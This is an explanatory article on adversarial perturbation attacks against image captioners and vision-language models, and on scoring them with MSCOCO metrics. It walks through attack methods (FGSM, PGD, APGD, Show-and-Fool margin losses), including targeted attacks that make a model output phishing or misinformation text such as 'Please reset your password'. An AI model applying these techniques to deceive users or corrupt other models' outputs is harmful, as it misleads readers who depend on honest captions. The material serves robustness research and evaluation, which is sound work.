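# Adversarial attacks on image captioning models and how MSCOCO is used to measure them

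## How do image captioners work, and what does it mean to attack one?

An image captioner is a neural network that takes an image and generates a sentence about it. People use captioners to describe web images to blind readers and to search photographs in ordinary language. An adversarial attack on a captioner is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the captioner describe it wrongly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) gave one of the earliest demonstrations in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*. Their captioner described a photograph of a stop sign as "A red stop sign sitting on the side of a road." After they altered the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, the caption became "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed."

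An attack can harm users who had no part in altering the image. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023) describes a third party who publishes doctored pictures so that an honest user's captioner outputs false news or a link to a malicious website. Researchers mostly use MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions, to measure how well such attacks work.

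### From pixels to a sentence

A captioner has an encoder, which turns the image into numerical features, and a decoder, which turns those features into words, one at a time. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) borrowed this arrangement from machine translation, where one network encoded the source sentence and another produced the translation. It replaced the sentence encoder with an image encoder.

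Write I for the image and S₁, S₂, …, S_N for the words of a caption S. The decoder assigns the caption a probability that is a product of word probabilities:

p(S | I) = p(S₁ | I) × p(S₂ | I, S₁) × … × p(S_N | I, S₁, …, S_{N−1})

Each factor is the probability of one word given the image and all the earlier words. By the chain rule of probability, their product is exactly the probability of the whole caption. The last "word" is a stop symbol, so the model also predicts the caption's length. Training adjusts the network's parameters to give human captions of the training images a high probability. In practice the software adds the logarithms of the factors, since a sum is easier to handle than a long product of small numbers.

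At each position the decoder computes a raw score, or logit, for every word in its vocabulary. The captioner in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (2017) had a vocabulary of 10,010 words, so it produced 10,010 logits per position. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(word k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the vocabulary held only "dog", "cat" and "bus", with logits of 3, 2 and 0. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. An attacker who raises the logit of "cat" by a little more than 1 makes it the most likely word.

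The captioner still needs a way to choose a sentence using these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most likely word at each position, but it can miss the most likely sentence. If "A" has probability 0.6 as the opening and its best continuation has probability 0.3, their combined probability is 0.18. Opening with "Two" at probability 0.4, followed by a continuation at 0.9, gives 0.36, but greedy decoding misses this sentence because it starts with "A". Beam search reduces the problem by keeping the k most likely partial sentences at every step. Vinyals and colleagues kept 20 and found that greedy decoding scored about two points lower on BLEU, a measure of caption quality.

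A decoder can also draw words at random according to their probabilities. *BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) used this method to produce varied captions, drawing each word only from the most likely words that together held 90% of the probability. In comparison, beam search tended to produce safe captions that were already common in the data.

Under greedy decoding, an attacker gets a chosen sentence exactly when each of its words has the highest logit at its position, given the words before it. If one word is wrong, the rest of the caption may be entirely different, because every later prediction depends on the words already generated.

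### How the image reaches the decoder

Captioners differ most in how the image features get into the decoder, and so in where a change to the picture can act.

Show-and-Tell, the captioner of Vinyals and colleagues, has the simplest route from image to caption. Its encoder is a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the image and produces a single vector, or list of numbers, for the whole picture. The decoder is an LSTM, a recurrent network that updates a running memory after each word. The vector enters that memory once, before the first word. Vinyals and colleagues also tried supplying it at every word, but the captions got worse because the network overfitted to noise in the images. Vo (2026) points out in *From Pixels to Prompts* that all visual information has to pass through that one vector and the recurrent memory, so an attacker who changes the vector changes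 all the image information the decoder receives.

Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, let the image in at every word. They took features from a lower layer of the convolutional network, which gave them a separate vector aᵢ for each location in the picture. Before each word, a small network scores every location, using its vector and the decoder's current memory. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the decoder receives the weighted average:

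context at word t = Σᵢ α_{t,i} aᵢ

The weights α are the "Attend" in Show-Attend-and-Tell. They change as the model generates the caption, so the location with the most weight for "dog" may differ from the one for "frisbee". A perturbation can therefore affect the caption by altering the features at a location or by moving the weight to a different one.

BLIP, by Li and colleagues, is built from transformers. In a transformer, each position in a sequence takes a weighted mixture of the other positions, a mechanism called self-attention, instead of relying on a running memory. BLIP's encoder cuts the image into square patches and computes a feature vector for each, plus one for the whole image. With 16-pixel patches, the 384 × 384 images used in the last stage of training give 576 patches each. In the decoder, self-attention lets each word draw only on earlier words, while cross-attention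 in every layer gives every text position access to the patch features.

BLIP's training data came largely from the web, where the text beside a picture often doesn't describe it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the model on MSCOCO, one to write replacement captions and the other to remove mismatched text. The model is still used in this field, and *CaptionFool* (2026), a paper on attacks, describes its design in detail.

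The newest design, the vision-language model, joins an image encoder to a large language model. Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo, an open-source model of this kind with 9 billion parameters. Its image encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give matching pictures and texts similar feature vectors. Extra cross-attention layers connect the encoder to MPT-7B, a language model pretrained on text. Vo describes another way to connect the two, which converts the image features into pseudo-words and places them before the text prompt. This leaves the language model almost unchanged.

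A vision-language model captions an image when the prompt asks for a caption, and it can also answer questions about the image. The prompt can include a few example images with captions to show the model what is wanted, and an attacker might alter these images too. The chain rule still applies, with each factor also conditioned on the prompt. Because the rule holds for all four designs, an attack that targets a caption's probability can be adapted from a 2014 captioner to a vision-language model with few changes.

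### The MSCOCO photographs and captions

Lin, Maire and colleagues built the collection, described in *Microsoft COCO* (2014), to test object recognition in cluttered everyday scenes. They gathered 328,000 images from the photo-sharing site Flickr and labeled 91 types of object that a four-year-old would recognize. Searching for "dog" tends to return photos of large, centered dogs, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car", which returned busier scenes with many other objects. The images contain 7.7 labeled objects on average, compared with 3.0 in ImageNet, the standard collection for image classification.

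*Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) added the captions a year later. Paid online workers wrote five for every image. They were told to use at least eight words and describe all the important parts of the scene. They were also told to leave out proper names, unimportant details, and guesses about the past or future, and not to start sentences with "There is". MSCOCO captions are therefore rather uniform, and a captioner trained on them learns the same plain style.

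The official 2014 release of MSCOCO has 82,783 training images, 40,504 validation images and 40,775 test images. Chen, Fang and colleagues kept the test captions private so that nobody could tune a captioner to them, and scored submissions on their own server. They collected 40 captions for each of 5,000 test images. According to the survey *From Show to Tell* (2021), MSCOCO is the most commonly used captioning dataset, and most papers avoid the official split to make evaluation easier.

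They use a split that goes back to Karpathy and Li (2014), who set aside 5,000 images for validation and 5,000 for testing in *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions*. Both sets come from the official validation images, whose captions are public. As *KENGIC* (2023) explains, the remaining 30,504 validation images join the official training set, which brings it to 113,287. Because this "Karpathy split" uses about three quarters of the official validation images for training, an attack on "MSCOCO validation images" may use images the captioner was trained on.

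### The size of a perturbation

The perturbation δ is the list of changes that the attacker adds to the pixel values, and the adversarial image is I + δ. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the usual measures of its size, or distortion. The ℓ2 distortion is the overall length of the list, and the ℓ∞ distortion is its largest single entry:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

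‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|)

Some attackers look for the smallest ℓ2 distortion that produces the caption they want, and report its size. Others first set a limit on the ℓ∞ distortion, called the budget ε, and report how much damage they can do within it. The budget limits how much each pixel value can change, but the attacker can change all of them.

Budgets are usually written as fractions of 255. An ordinary 8-bit image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so 1/255 of the full range is one brightness step. If a pixel has red at 120, green at 85 and blue at 60, a budget of 1/255 means the red in the saved image can be 119, 120 or 121, and green and blue can also change by one step in either direction. That allows 27 colors, which a person could hardly tell apart. With a budget of 4/255, the red can range from 116 to 124.

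ℓ2 and ℓ∞ can rank the same two changes in opposite order. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 color values. Moving every one of them by a single step gives an ℓ∞ distortion of 0.004 and an ℓ2 distortion of about 1.5. Turning one value from fully off to fully on gives an ℓ2 distortion of only 1.0, and an ℓ∞ distortion as large as it can be. Carlini and Wagner grant that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

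The measured ℓ2 distortion also depends on the scale of the pixel values. Carlini and Wagner use a range of 0 to 1, while Chen, Zhang and colleagues use −1 to 1 in their captioning attack, so the same change to an image has twice the ℓ2 distortion on their scale.

### What the attacker wants and knows

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a caption or particular words in advance and tries to make the model produce them. In an untargeted attack, the attacker only tries to make the caption wrong, which is easier.

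Attackers also differ in their access to the model. In the white-box setting, they know the whole model, including its parameters, as anyone can by downloading an open-source captioner. In the gray-box setting, they know only part of it, usually the encoder in the case of captioners. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) avoids the term "gray-box" because partial knowledge can still be extensive, and treats the case as a restricted white-box attack.

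A black-box attacker doesn't know the model's internals, though some can submit images and read the outputs. This attacker can craft the image on a surrogate, a model they control, and rely on transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one model often fools another. An attacker who can query a model can also train a substitute for it and attack that, so Carlini and Wagner consider white-box tests realistic even for closed systems.

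None of these attacks changes the trained captioner. A backdoor attack, by contrast, corrupts the training data so that a trigger in a later image makes the captioner behave as the attacker intended.

### Following the gradient

White-box attacks rely on a calculation also used in training. Training a network involves computing how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss, a measure of error, and then adjusting the parameters to reduce it. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes how much a small change in each pixel value would change the loss. The list of these rates of change is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.

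For a captioner, the natural loss is the negative log probability of a caption y:

loss(δ) = −[log p(y₁ | I + δ) + log p(y₂ | y₁, I + δ) + …]

The attacker feeds the words of y to the decoder as the "earlier words", regardless of what the captioner would have generated. Only the image varies, so the attacker can backpropagate from the caption's probability through the decoder and encoder to the pixels. In a targeted attack, y is the desired caption and the attacker minimizes the loss, while in an untargeted attack, y is a correct caption and the attacker maximizes it. Schlarmann and Hein used one of the human MSCOCO captions as y.

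The cheapest gradient attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it for image classifiers as the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

The attack moves every pixel value up or down by the whole budget, in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why such faint changes have any effect. A linear unit multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by ε × n × the average size of a weight. For the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 picture and a budget of 1/255, that is about 590 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its contributions tend to cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real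 networks, though more complex than a single linear unit, behave linearly enough for the sum to matter.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

I_{t+1} = Π(I_t + α × sign(gradient at I_t))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. With a budget of 4/255 and steps of 2/255, a red value of 120 goes to 122, then to 124, and the projection keeps it at 124 if the gradient still points up. The attack can also start from a random point within the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the source of PGD in its usual form, reports that runs from different random starts often ended at solutions of similar quality, which is some evidence that the method does not depend on a lucky start. PGD remains the standard test, according to *Adversarial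 Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

Its weak point is the step size, which the user has to choose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD's progress often stalls after a few steps and that the result depends heavily on this choice. Their version, Auto-PGD or APGD, sets the step size itself:

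1. It starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole budget, and carries over part of each previous move as momentum.
2. At fixed checkpoints it reviews its progress. In a run of 100 steps these fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also does so if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size has not changed.
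4. After each halving it goes back to the best image so far and continues from there.

APGD requires the user to choose only the number of steps. It used the ordinary classification loss and beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 classifiers trained to resist attack. Schlarmann and Hein applied it to captioning by replacing the classification loss with the caption loss, and they set the initial step size to ε because that made the attack stronger.

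Every claim about defense depends on the strength of the attack used to test it, since a failed attack may mean that the model is robust or only that the attack was weak. Croce and Hein ran a set of attacks that included APGD on more than 50 published classifiers. In all but one case, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

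### Why a caption is harder to attack than a label

Most of these methods come from image classification, where the output is one label from a fixed list, such as the 1,000 classes of the usual ImageNet task. Captioners have no such list, and a vocabulary of 10,010 words allows about 10³² eight-word strings. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to enumerate. Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that if each caption were treated as a separate class, there could be more classes than training images.

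The words in a caption also depend on one another. *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) calls this a structured output and argues that it complicates the gradient. The difficulty is clearest when the attacker fixes some words and leaves others open, because the probability of such a partial caption is a sum over every possible way to fill the gaps.

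It is also harder to define a wrong caption than a wrong label, because a photograph of a cat has one correct label in a classification test but many correct captions. For the stop sign, the captioner's second choice was "A stop sign on the corner of a street", which is as good as its first. Chen, Fang and colleagues saw the same variety among their human writers. Writers are likely to mention an elephant if the picture contains one, but they use a word like "bright" inconsistently even when it applies.

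So an untargeted attack can meet its objective without causing an error, because it may lower the probability of one correct caption only for the captioner to produce another. The amount of changed text doesn't show whether the new caption is wrong, since two correct captions can have almost no words in common and changing a single word, such as "sign" to "bear", can make a caption false.

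## How is a changed caption scored on MSCOCO?

Researchers score a targeted attack by how close the new caption is to the one the attacker wanted, and an untargeted attack by how far the new caption is from a correct description of the image. A targeted attack can do well on the second measure and badly on the first. This happens if, for example, the attacker wants a stop sign to be captioned as a teddy bear on a bed, but the captioner describes a dog on a couch.

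A changed caption is usually scored against either the human captions in MSCOCO or the captioner's own caption for the unaltered image. Scoring against the captioner's own caption measures only change, which may be an improvement if that caption was wrong.

### Exact and partial matches

The strictest criterion for a targeted attack is an exact match. Chen, Zhang and colleagues counted their attack, Show-and-Fool, as successful only if the new caption was identical to the target. When they targeted keywords instead of a sentence, the caption had to contain all of them, in any order. In a third experiment, they tried attacks designed for image classifiers on a captioner and required only one word from the target label or from the categories up to five levels above it, so a caption mentioning "food" could count as a success for the target "broccoli". The success rates of the paper's three experiments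 therefore can't be compared directly.

Xu, Wu and colleagues also required an exact match, though only at the positions where the attacker had fixed a word. To give credit for near misses, they added two measures that compare the captions position by position:

precision = fixed positions with the right word / fixed positions the caption reaches

recall = fixed positions with the right word / all fixed positions

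Recall is lower than precision only when the caption ends too early. Both measures are very sensitive to word order. If the target is "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard" and the captioner inserts "young" before "man", every later word shifts one place. Only the opening "A" stays in position, so precision and recall are both 1/10.

*Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* (Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) argued that exact match is too strict, because two quite different captions can both be correct. It also counted an attack as successful if the new caption's METEOR score against the target was above a threshold, and reported results for 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25.

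METEOR pairs up the words of two captions, accepting synonyms, words with the same stem and paraphrases as well as identical words. If P is the share of the new caption's words that have a partner and R is the share of the target's words that do, then:

METEOR = P × R / (αP + (1 − α)R) × (1 − γ(c/m)^θ)

Here m is the number of matched words, c is the number of unbroken runs they form, and α, γ and θ are constants. The last factor lowers the score when the matched words are scattered or in a different order.

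Aafaq and colleagues gave an example of a caption at each level. The target was "A black and white dog sits next to a bottle on the ground":

| METEOR score | New caption |
|---|---|
| Above 0.25 | "a black and white dog sitting in a kitchen" |
| Above 0.20 | "a dog looks around while sitting in a room" |
| Above 0.15 | "a dog that is laying down on ground" |
| Below 0.15 (failure) | "a dog looking around with open mouth" |

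None of these captions mentions the bottle. The failed caption names the correct animal, as the successful ones do, so the lowest threshold separates captions of rather similar quality. The success rate depends heavily on the criterion. At the largest perturbation size, it was 64.1% against Show-and-Tell with exact match and 90.1% with a threshold of 0.15.

Some captions unrelated to the target may also pass a threshold of 0.15. In one of Chen, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the captions of attacked images still averaged a METEOR score of 0.110 against the original captions, even at the settings that changed the captions most. If captions about different things average around 0.11, some will probably exceed 0.15 by chance.

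### Counting shared words

BLEU comes from machine translation and counts the word sequences that a caption shares with one or more reference captions. Chen, Fang and colleagues give the version used on the MSCOCO server:

BLEU-N = b × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

p₁ is the share of the caption's words that also occur in a reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in a single reference, so a caption can't get a high score by repeating "a". Since these shares favor short captions, BLEU also has a brevity penalty b. It equals 1 if the caption is longer than the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the caption.

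Chen, Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of a bathroom until Show-and-Tell produced the target caption, "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard". They then gave the altered image to Show-Attend-and-Tell, which produced "A man on a surfboard in the air".

Five of the eight words in this second caption have a match in the target ("a" twice, "man", "on" and "surfboard"), so the share p₁ is 5/8. The target has ten words, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 10/8) = e^(−0.25), or about 0.78. BLEU-1 is 5/8 × 0.78, or about 0.49.

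Before the attack, Show-Attend-and-Tell had described the image as "A bathroom with a sink and a mirror". The surfing caption is unrelated to this description but still gets a BLEU-1 of 2/8, or 0.25, because both contain the word "a" at least twice. There is no brevity penalty, since both captions have eight words.

Matching longer word sequences removes this accidental credit, but it can also remove credit the caption deserves. BLEU-2 is 0.33 against the target and 0 against the bathroom caption, a clearer separation. BLEU-4 is 0 against both, because the surfing caption shares no three consecutive words with either. Chen, Fang and colleagues warn that BLEU works poorly on individual sentences for this reason. It works better when it adds up the matches over a whole set of images.

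ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both captions, even if other words come between them. Here that sequence is "a man on a surfboard", which makes up 5 of the caption's 8 words and 5 of the target's 10. ROUGE-L combines these two fractions, giving somewhat more weight to the target's, for a score of 0.54. The score against the bathroom caption is 0.25.

To establish what a good score would be, Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared the captions that the two models gave to the same unaltered images. The average BLEU-1 was 0.649, so an attack that worked equally well on both models would be unlikely to score higher. At the strongest attack setting, the captions for the attacked images scored 0.534 against the target captions and 0.339 against the original ones.

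Human captions don't score especially well either. Chen, Fang and colleagues collected an extra human caption for each test image and scored it against the other five, which gave a BLEU-1 of 0.663 and a BLEU-4 of 0.217. With 40 references per image, the scores were 0.880 and 0.471, because the captions had more chances to match, not because they were better.

### Same words, different meaning

*SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) compares two MSCOCO captions of different images, "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field". Because they share the phrase "standing on top of a", the giraffe caption has a BLEU-4 of 0.42 against the other, about twice the average for a human caption of the right image. The paper also gives two captions of the same image that have no words in common, one about a "metal pot" with "diced veggies"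 and the other about a "pan" with "chopped vegetables".

An attacker could exploit this weakness by changing a single word. If the correct caption is "A man is holding a phone in front of a store" and an attack changes "phone" to "gun", ten of the eleven words still match. BLEU-1 is 0.91 and BLEU-4 is 0.70, so the attack would appear to have failed by either score, even though the caption now describes an armed man.

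SPICE, the score that Anderson and colleagues proposed, compares statements instead of word sequences. A parser breaks each caption into statements about objects, attributes and relations, such as "girl", "girl is young" and "girl on top of court". Synonyms count as matches. SPICE is the harmonic mean of the share of the new caption's statements that appear in the references and the share of the references' statements that appear in the new caption. The giraffe caption gets 0 against the girl caption because their statements involve different objects.

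SPICE is less helpful when "phone" is changed to "gun". Suppose the parser finds five statements in the phone caption: a man, a phone, a store, the man holding the phone, and the man in front of the store. The change makes two of them wrong, and SPICE is still 0.6. Like the other scores that use references, it can't give more weight to the error that matters most to a user.

### CIDEr and its practical floor

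CIDEr, which Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed for image descriptions, gives more weight to rarer word sequences. The weight of a sequence in a caption is:

(times it occurs / all sequences of that length in the caption) × log(number of images / number of images whose references contain it)

In a set of 5,000 images, the logarithm is 4.6 for a word found in the references of 50 images and 0 for a word found in the references of all 5,000. Matching "surfboard" therefore raises the score much more than matching "a", which adds almost nothing.

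CIDEr then treats the weights in each caption as a vector and takes the cosine similarity between the new caption and each reference. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if the captions have no word sequences in common. CIDEr averages these similarities over the references and over sequence lengths of one to four words. The MSCOCO server uses a variant called CIDEr-D, which adds a penalty for differences in length, limits the benefit of repeating words, and multiplies the result by 10. Papers usually multiply the score by a further 100.

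On that scale, the extra human captions collected by Chen, Fang and colleagues scored 85.4, and the best captioner that Schlarmann and Hein knew of in 2023 scored 155.1. The two scores may come from different test images. A captioner trained on MSCOCO also learns the wording that the dataset's caption writers have in common, while an individual writer may choose less typical words. The gap therefore doesn't mean that the captioner described images almost twice as well as people do.

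An entirely wrong caption can still score slightly above 0, the lowest possible score. To find a realistic floor, Schlarmann and Hein took 1,000 human MSCOCO captions and shuffled them so that they no longer matched their images. Over 100 random shuffles, the average CIDEr score was 3.01, with a standard deviation of 0.81. If an attack lowers a captioner's score to about 3, its captions are therefore no more accurate than captions of random MSCOCO images. Some attacks lower the score even further, probably because they also destroy the plain MSCOCO style that the shuffled captions still have.

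Aafaq and colleagues' results show how much the apparent damage depends on the choice of score. For one of their captioners, the strongest attack reduced BLEU-1 by about a third, from 65.3 to 42.9, but reduced CIDEr by 87%, from 77.0 to 10.1, and SPICE by 79%, from 15.5 to 3.3. They took the small change in BLEU-1 to mean that most of the words stayed the same. This may be true, but many of the surviving matches could be words like "a" and "on", which would fit with the much larger fall in CIDEr.

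### Checking the scores against human judgment

Anderson and colleagues tested the scores on the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge, in which people had rated captions from 15 systems and a set of human captions. SPICE correlated at 0.88 with the share of captions that people considered at least as good as a human one, while CIDEr correlated at 0.43. But people had also rated whether the captions were correct, which matters more for attacks, and on that measure CIDEr did almost as well as SPICE.

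Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues tested in *CLIPScore* (2021) whether scores can detect a single wrong detail. They used the dataset from *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption* (2017), in which Shekhar and colleagues made one word of a human MSCOCO caption wrong, for example by changing "motorcycle" to "bicycle". Shekhar and colleagues generated several wrong versions of each caption and used a captioning model to select the hardest one. Hessel and colleagues then checked how often each score was higher for the true caption than for the false one, which guessing would get right half the time.

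| Score | Correlation with rated correctness | True caption scored higher, one reference | True caption scored higher, four references |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.58 | 66.5% | 82.6% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.65 | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| METEOR | 0.86 | 78.8% | 85.4% |
| CIDEr | 0.81 | 82.5% | 90.6% |
| SPICE | 0.89 | 75.5% | 86.1% |
| CLIPScore | not tested | 87.2% | 87.2% |

CIDEr is a reasonable choice on this evidence, especially with several references, but the correlations come from only 16 sets of captions, none of which involved an attack. The test with false captions also doesn't show how much lower they scored. An attack that changes "phone" to "gun" could lower the score every time, but by only a few points.

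CLIPScore, the last row of the table, needs no references. Hessel and colleagues used CLIP to turn the image and the caption into feature vectors v and c, and defined the score as:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

CLIPScore multiplies the cosine similarity between an image and its caption by 2.5. The similarities were rarely above 0.4, so this stretches the scores over a range from about 0 to 1. On a set of photographs whose captions experts had rated, CLIPScore agreed with the ratings better (rank correlation 0.51) than CIDEr (0.44) or SPICE (0.45) did.

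Many vision-language models use a CLIP encoder, so an image perturbation made to fool one of them may also distort the score. Computing v from the untouched image avoids this.

*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026), a paper on defenses, uses CLIPScore for its MSCOCO captions. It describes CLIPScore as the similarity between the generated captions and the ground-truth descriptions, whereas the original definition compares a caption with the image. Under attack, the score of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open-source vision-language model, fell from 0.858 to 0.753. It is hard to tell whether this fall is small without a floor like the one for CIDEr. If mismatched captions scored around 0.7 on this scale, the attack would have done most of the damage it could.

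Researchers have also begun to use language models to score captions. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, attacked captioners in 12 languages. They used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to score how similar each generated caption was to one human caption of the same image in the same language. They reported CIDEr only for English, where they considered it precise and comparable.

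A judge of this kind can recognize that "pot" and "pan" mean nearly the same thing and that "phone" and "gun" do not. But it was given only the two captions, not the image, so a correct caption could lose points for describing something the human writer had left out. Malik and colleagues list the judge's reliability among their study's limitations.

### Does it make sense to count untargeted successes?

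Xu, Wu and colleagues thought it made "no sense" to score an untargeted attack by counting how many captions changed. They tried lowering the probability of the caption that Show-Attend-and-Tell had given to the original image, and in their two examples the new captions were ungrammatical. They argued that an attacked classifier always moves from one meaningful label to another, but a captioner can easily be pushed into one of the huge number of meaningless word strings around a caption. Doing so shows little about whether an attacker could mislead anyone.

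A count of changed captions would include cases where one correct caption replaces another. Schlarmann and Hein instead reported how far the average CIDEr score fell. This measure handles harmless rewording fairly well, because a different but correct caption often shares words with some of the five human captions. It also reflects how wrong a caption is, and the result can be compared with the score for the shuffled captions.

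The fall in CIDEr doesn't fully answer Xu, Wu and colleagues, because it can't distinguish nonsense from a believable false caption. In Schlarmann and Hein's experiments, the model captioned an attacked photo of giraffes with the words "spider web" over and over, and an attacked photo of Japanese food with a sentence about Serena Williams and her husband at an inauguration. Both captions would have a CIDEr score near 0, but only the second could deceive a reader. The average score also doesn't show how the damage is spread across captions. If CIDEr falls by half, the attack may have ruined half the captions or made all of them somewhat worse.

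Whether untargeted attacks produce gibberish seems to depend on the captioner. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, most of the captions that Schlarmann and Hein show are fluent sentences about something that isn't in the picture. Their captioner's decoder was a large language model trained on far more text than the MSCOCO captions.

### Choosing the images and the targets

Most studies attack a random sample of MSCOCO images. Chen, Zhang and colleagues; Xu, Wu and colleagues; and Schlarmann and Hein each used 1,000 images, while Malik and colleagues used 500. One reason for sampling is the time attacks take. Show-and-Fool took about 38 seconds to run 1,000 steps on one image.

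For a targeted attack, researchers also need a target caption. Chen, Zhang and colleagues picked another validation image at random and used the model's own caption for it, because a captioner can only produce the kinds of sentences it has learned. If its training captions included no passive sentences, an attack aimed at one might fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the image. Xu, Wu and colleagues used the same approach with five targets per image, for a total of 5,000 attacks on each captioner.

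Xu, Wu and colleagues also tried target captions in other styles, and the results support this concern. Of their three captioners, only Show-Attend-and-Tell could produce passive sentences, and none could produce sentences with attributive clauses, such as "a man who is holding a dog". A high success rate on the usual targets therefore shows that an attacker can get a caption the model would give to some other photograph, but not that they can get any sentence they choose.

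Aafaq and colleagues assumed an attacker with no access to the decoder, so they selected a target image instead of a target caption. They tried to give the attacked image features similar to the target image's, then compared the captions of the two images.

Schlarmann and Hein wanted to test sentences that a real attacker might use, so they gave every image the same target, such as "Please reset your password". They counted an attack as successful if the output contained the whole target, even with other text around it. CIDEr can't score these attacks because, when every image has the same reference, each word sequence in it occurs in the references of all the images. The logarithm in CIDEr's formula is then 0, so the target has no weight.

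The output was cut to the length of the target and scored with BLEU-4 to give partial credit. How much this adds depends on the target. "Please reset your password" contains only one four-word sequence, so BLEU-4 gives almost no credit for a near miss. With a budget of 1/255 and no example images in the prompt, the success rate was 51.66% and BLEU-4 was 51.51. For the eight-word target "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination", the success rate was 4.00% but BLEU-4 was 10.04, because some of the failed attacks produced part of the sentence.

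## How can an attacker make the captioner say a chosen sentence?

An attacker who knows the whole model can treat a chosen sentence as an optimization problem and look for the smallest perturbation that makes the captioner produce it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Show-and-Fool*, an early version of their paper on the stop-sign attack, adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack on image classifiers for this purpose. Their attack looks for the perturbation δ that minimizes:

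c × loss(I + δ) + ‖δ‖₂²

Show-and-Fool minimizes the sum of the squared ℓ2 distortion and a loss, weighted by a constant c, that measures how far the captioner is from producing the target caption. A larger c makes success more likely but allows a larger change to the image. Unlike PGD, which limits the size of the change, Show-and-Fool only penalizes large changes.

### Keeping the pixel values valid

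The altered image still has to be an image, which on Chen and colleagues' scale means that every pixel value lies between −1 and 1. They guaranteed this with a change of variables:

I + δ = tanh(y + w), where y = arctanh(I)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps any real number to a value between −1 and 1, so the attacker can change w freely. Setting w = 0 gives back the original image.

A bright pixel value of 0.9 has a y of 1.47. Adding 1 directly to the pixel value would give 1.9, which is impossible because it is brighter than white. Setting w to 1 instead gives tanh(1.47 + 1), or about 0.986. The same w moves a mid-gray value of 0 to 0.76, so a step in w has less effect on values already close to black or white. A value of exactly 1 would need an infinite y, so the software has to shrink the range slightly first.

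With the constraint gone, an ordinary optimizer can solve the problem. Chen and colleagues ran Adam, a gradient method that adapts the step size for each variable, on w for 1,000 steps.

### Two losses for a target caption

As in other white-box attacks on captioners, the attacker feeds the decoder the words of the target caption when computing the loss. The resulting loss changes smoothly with the pixels, whereas the generated caption changes in jumps.

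Chen and colleagues proposed two losses. One is the negative log probability of the target caption, the natural loss for any captioner. The other uses the logits directly and requires each target word to beat its strongest rival by a margin m:

loss = Σ_t max(−m, highest logit of any other word at t − logit of the target word at t)

With a margin of 1, a single position contributes the following amounts:

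| Target word's logit | Strongest rival's logit | Difference | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5.2 | 4.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 6.2 | 4.9 | −1.3 | −1 |

In the first row, the rival would appear in the caption. In the second, the target word is ahead, but the optimizer can still lower the loss by widening the gap. In the third, the gap exceeds the margin, so the contribution stays at −1 and its gradient is zero, which leaves the optimizer to work on words that are still behind. A margin of 1 makes the target word at least e (about 2.7) times as likely as its rival.

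The margin is enough for greedy decoding but not always for beam search, which might find another sentence with a higher total probability. Chen and colleagues' published code has a setting for the beam size. Unlike the log-probability loss, the printed formula leaves out the stop symbol, so it doesn't make the caption end at the right place.

The log-probability loss never levels off in this way. It still falls when a word's probability rises from 90% to 99%, even though the word is already the most likely choice. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it produced smaller perturbations than the margin loss did, although rewarding such increases might be expected to add unnecessary distortion.

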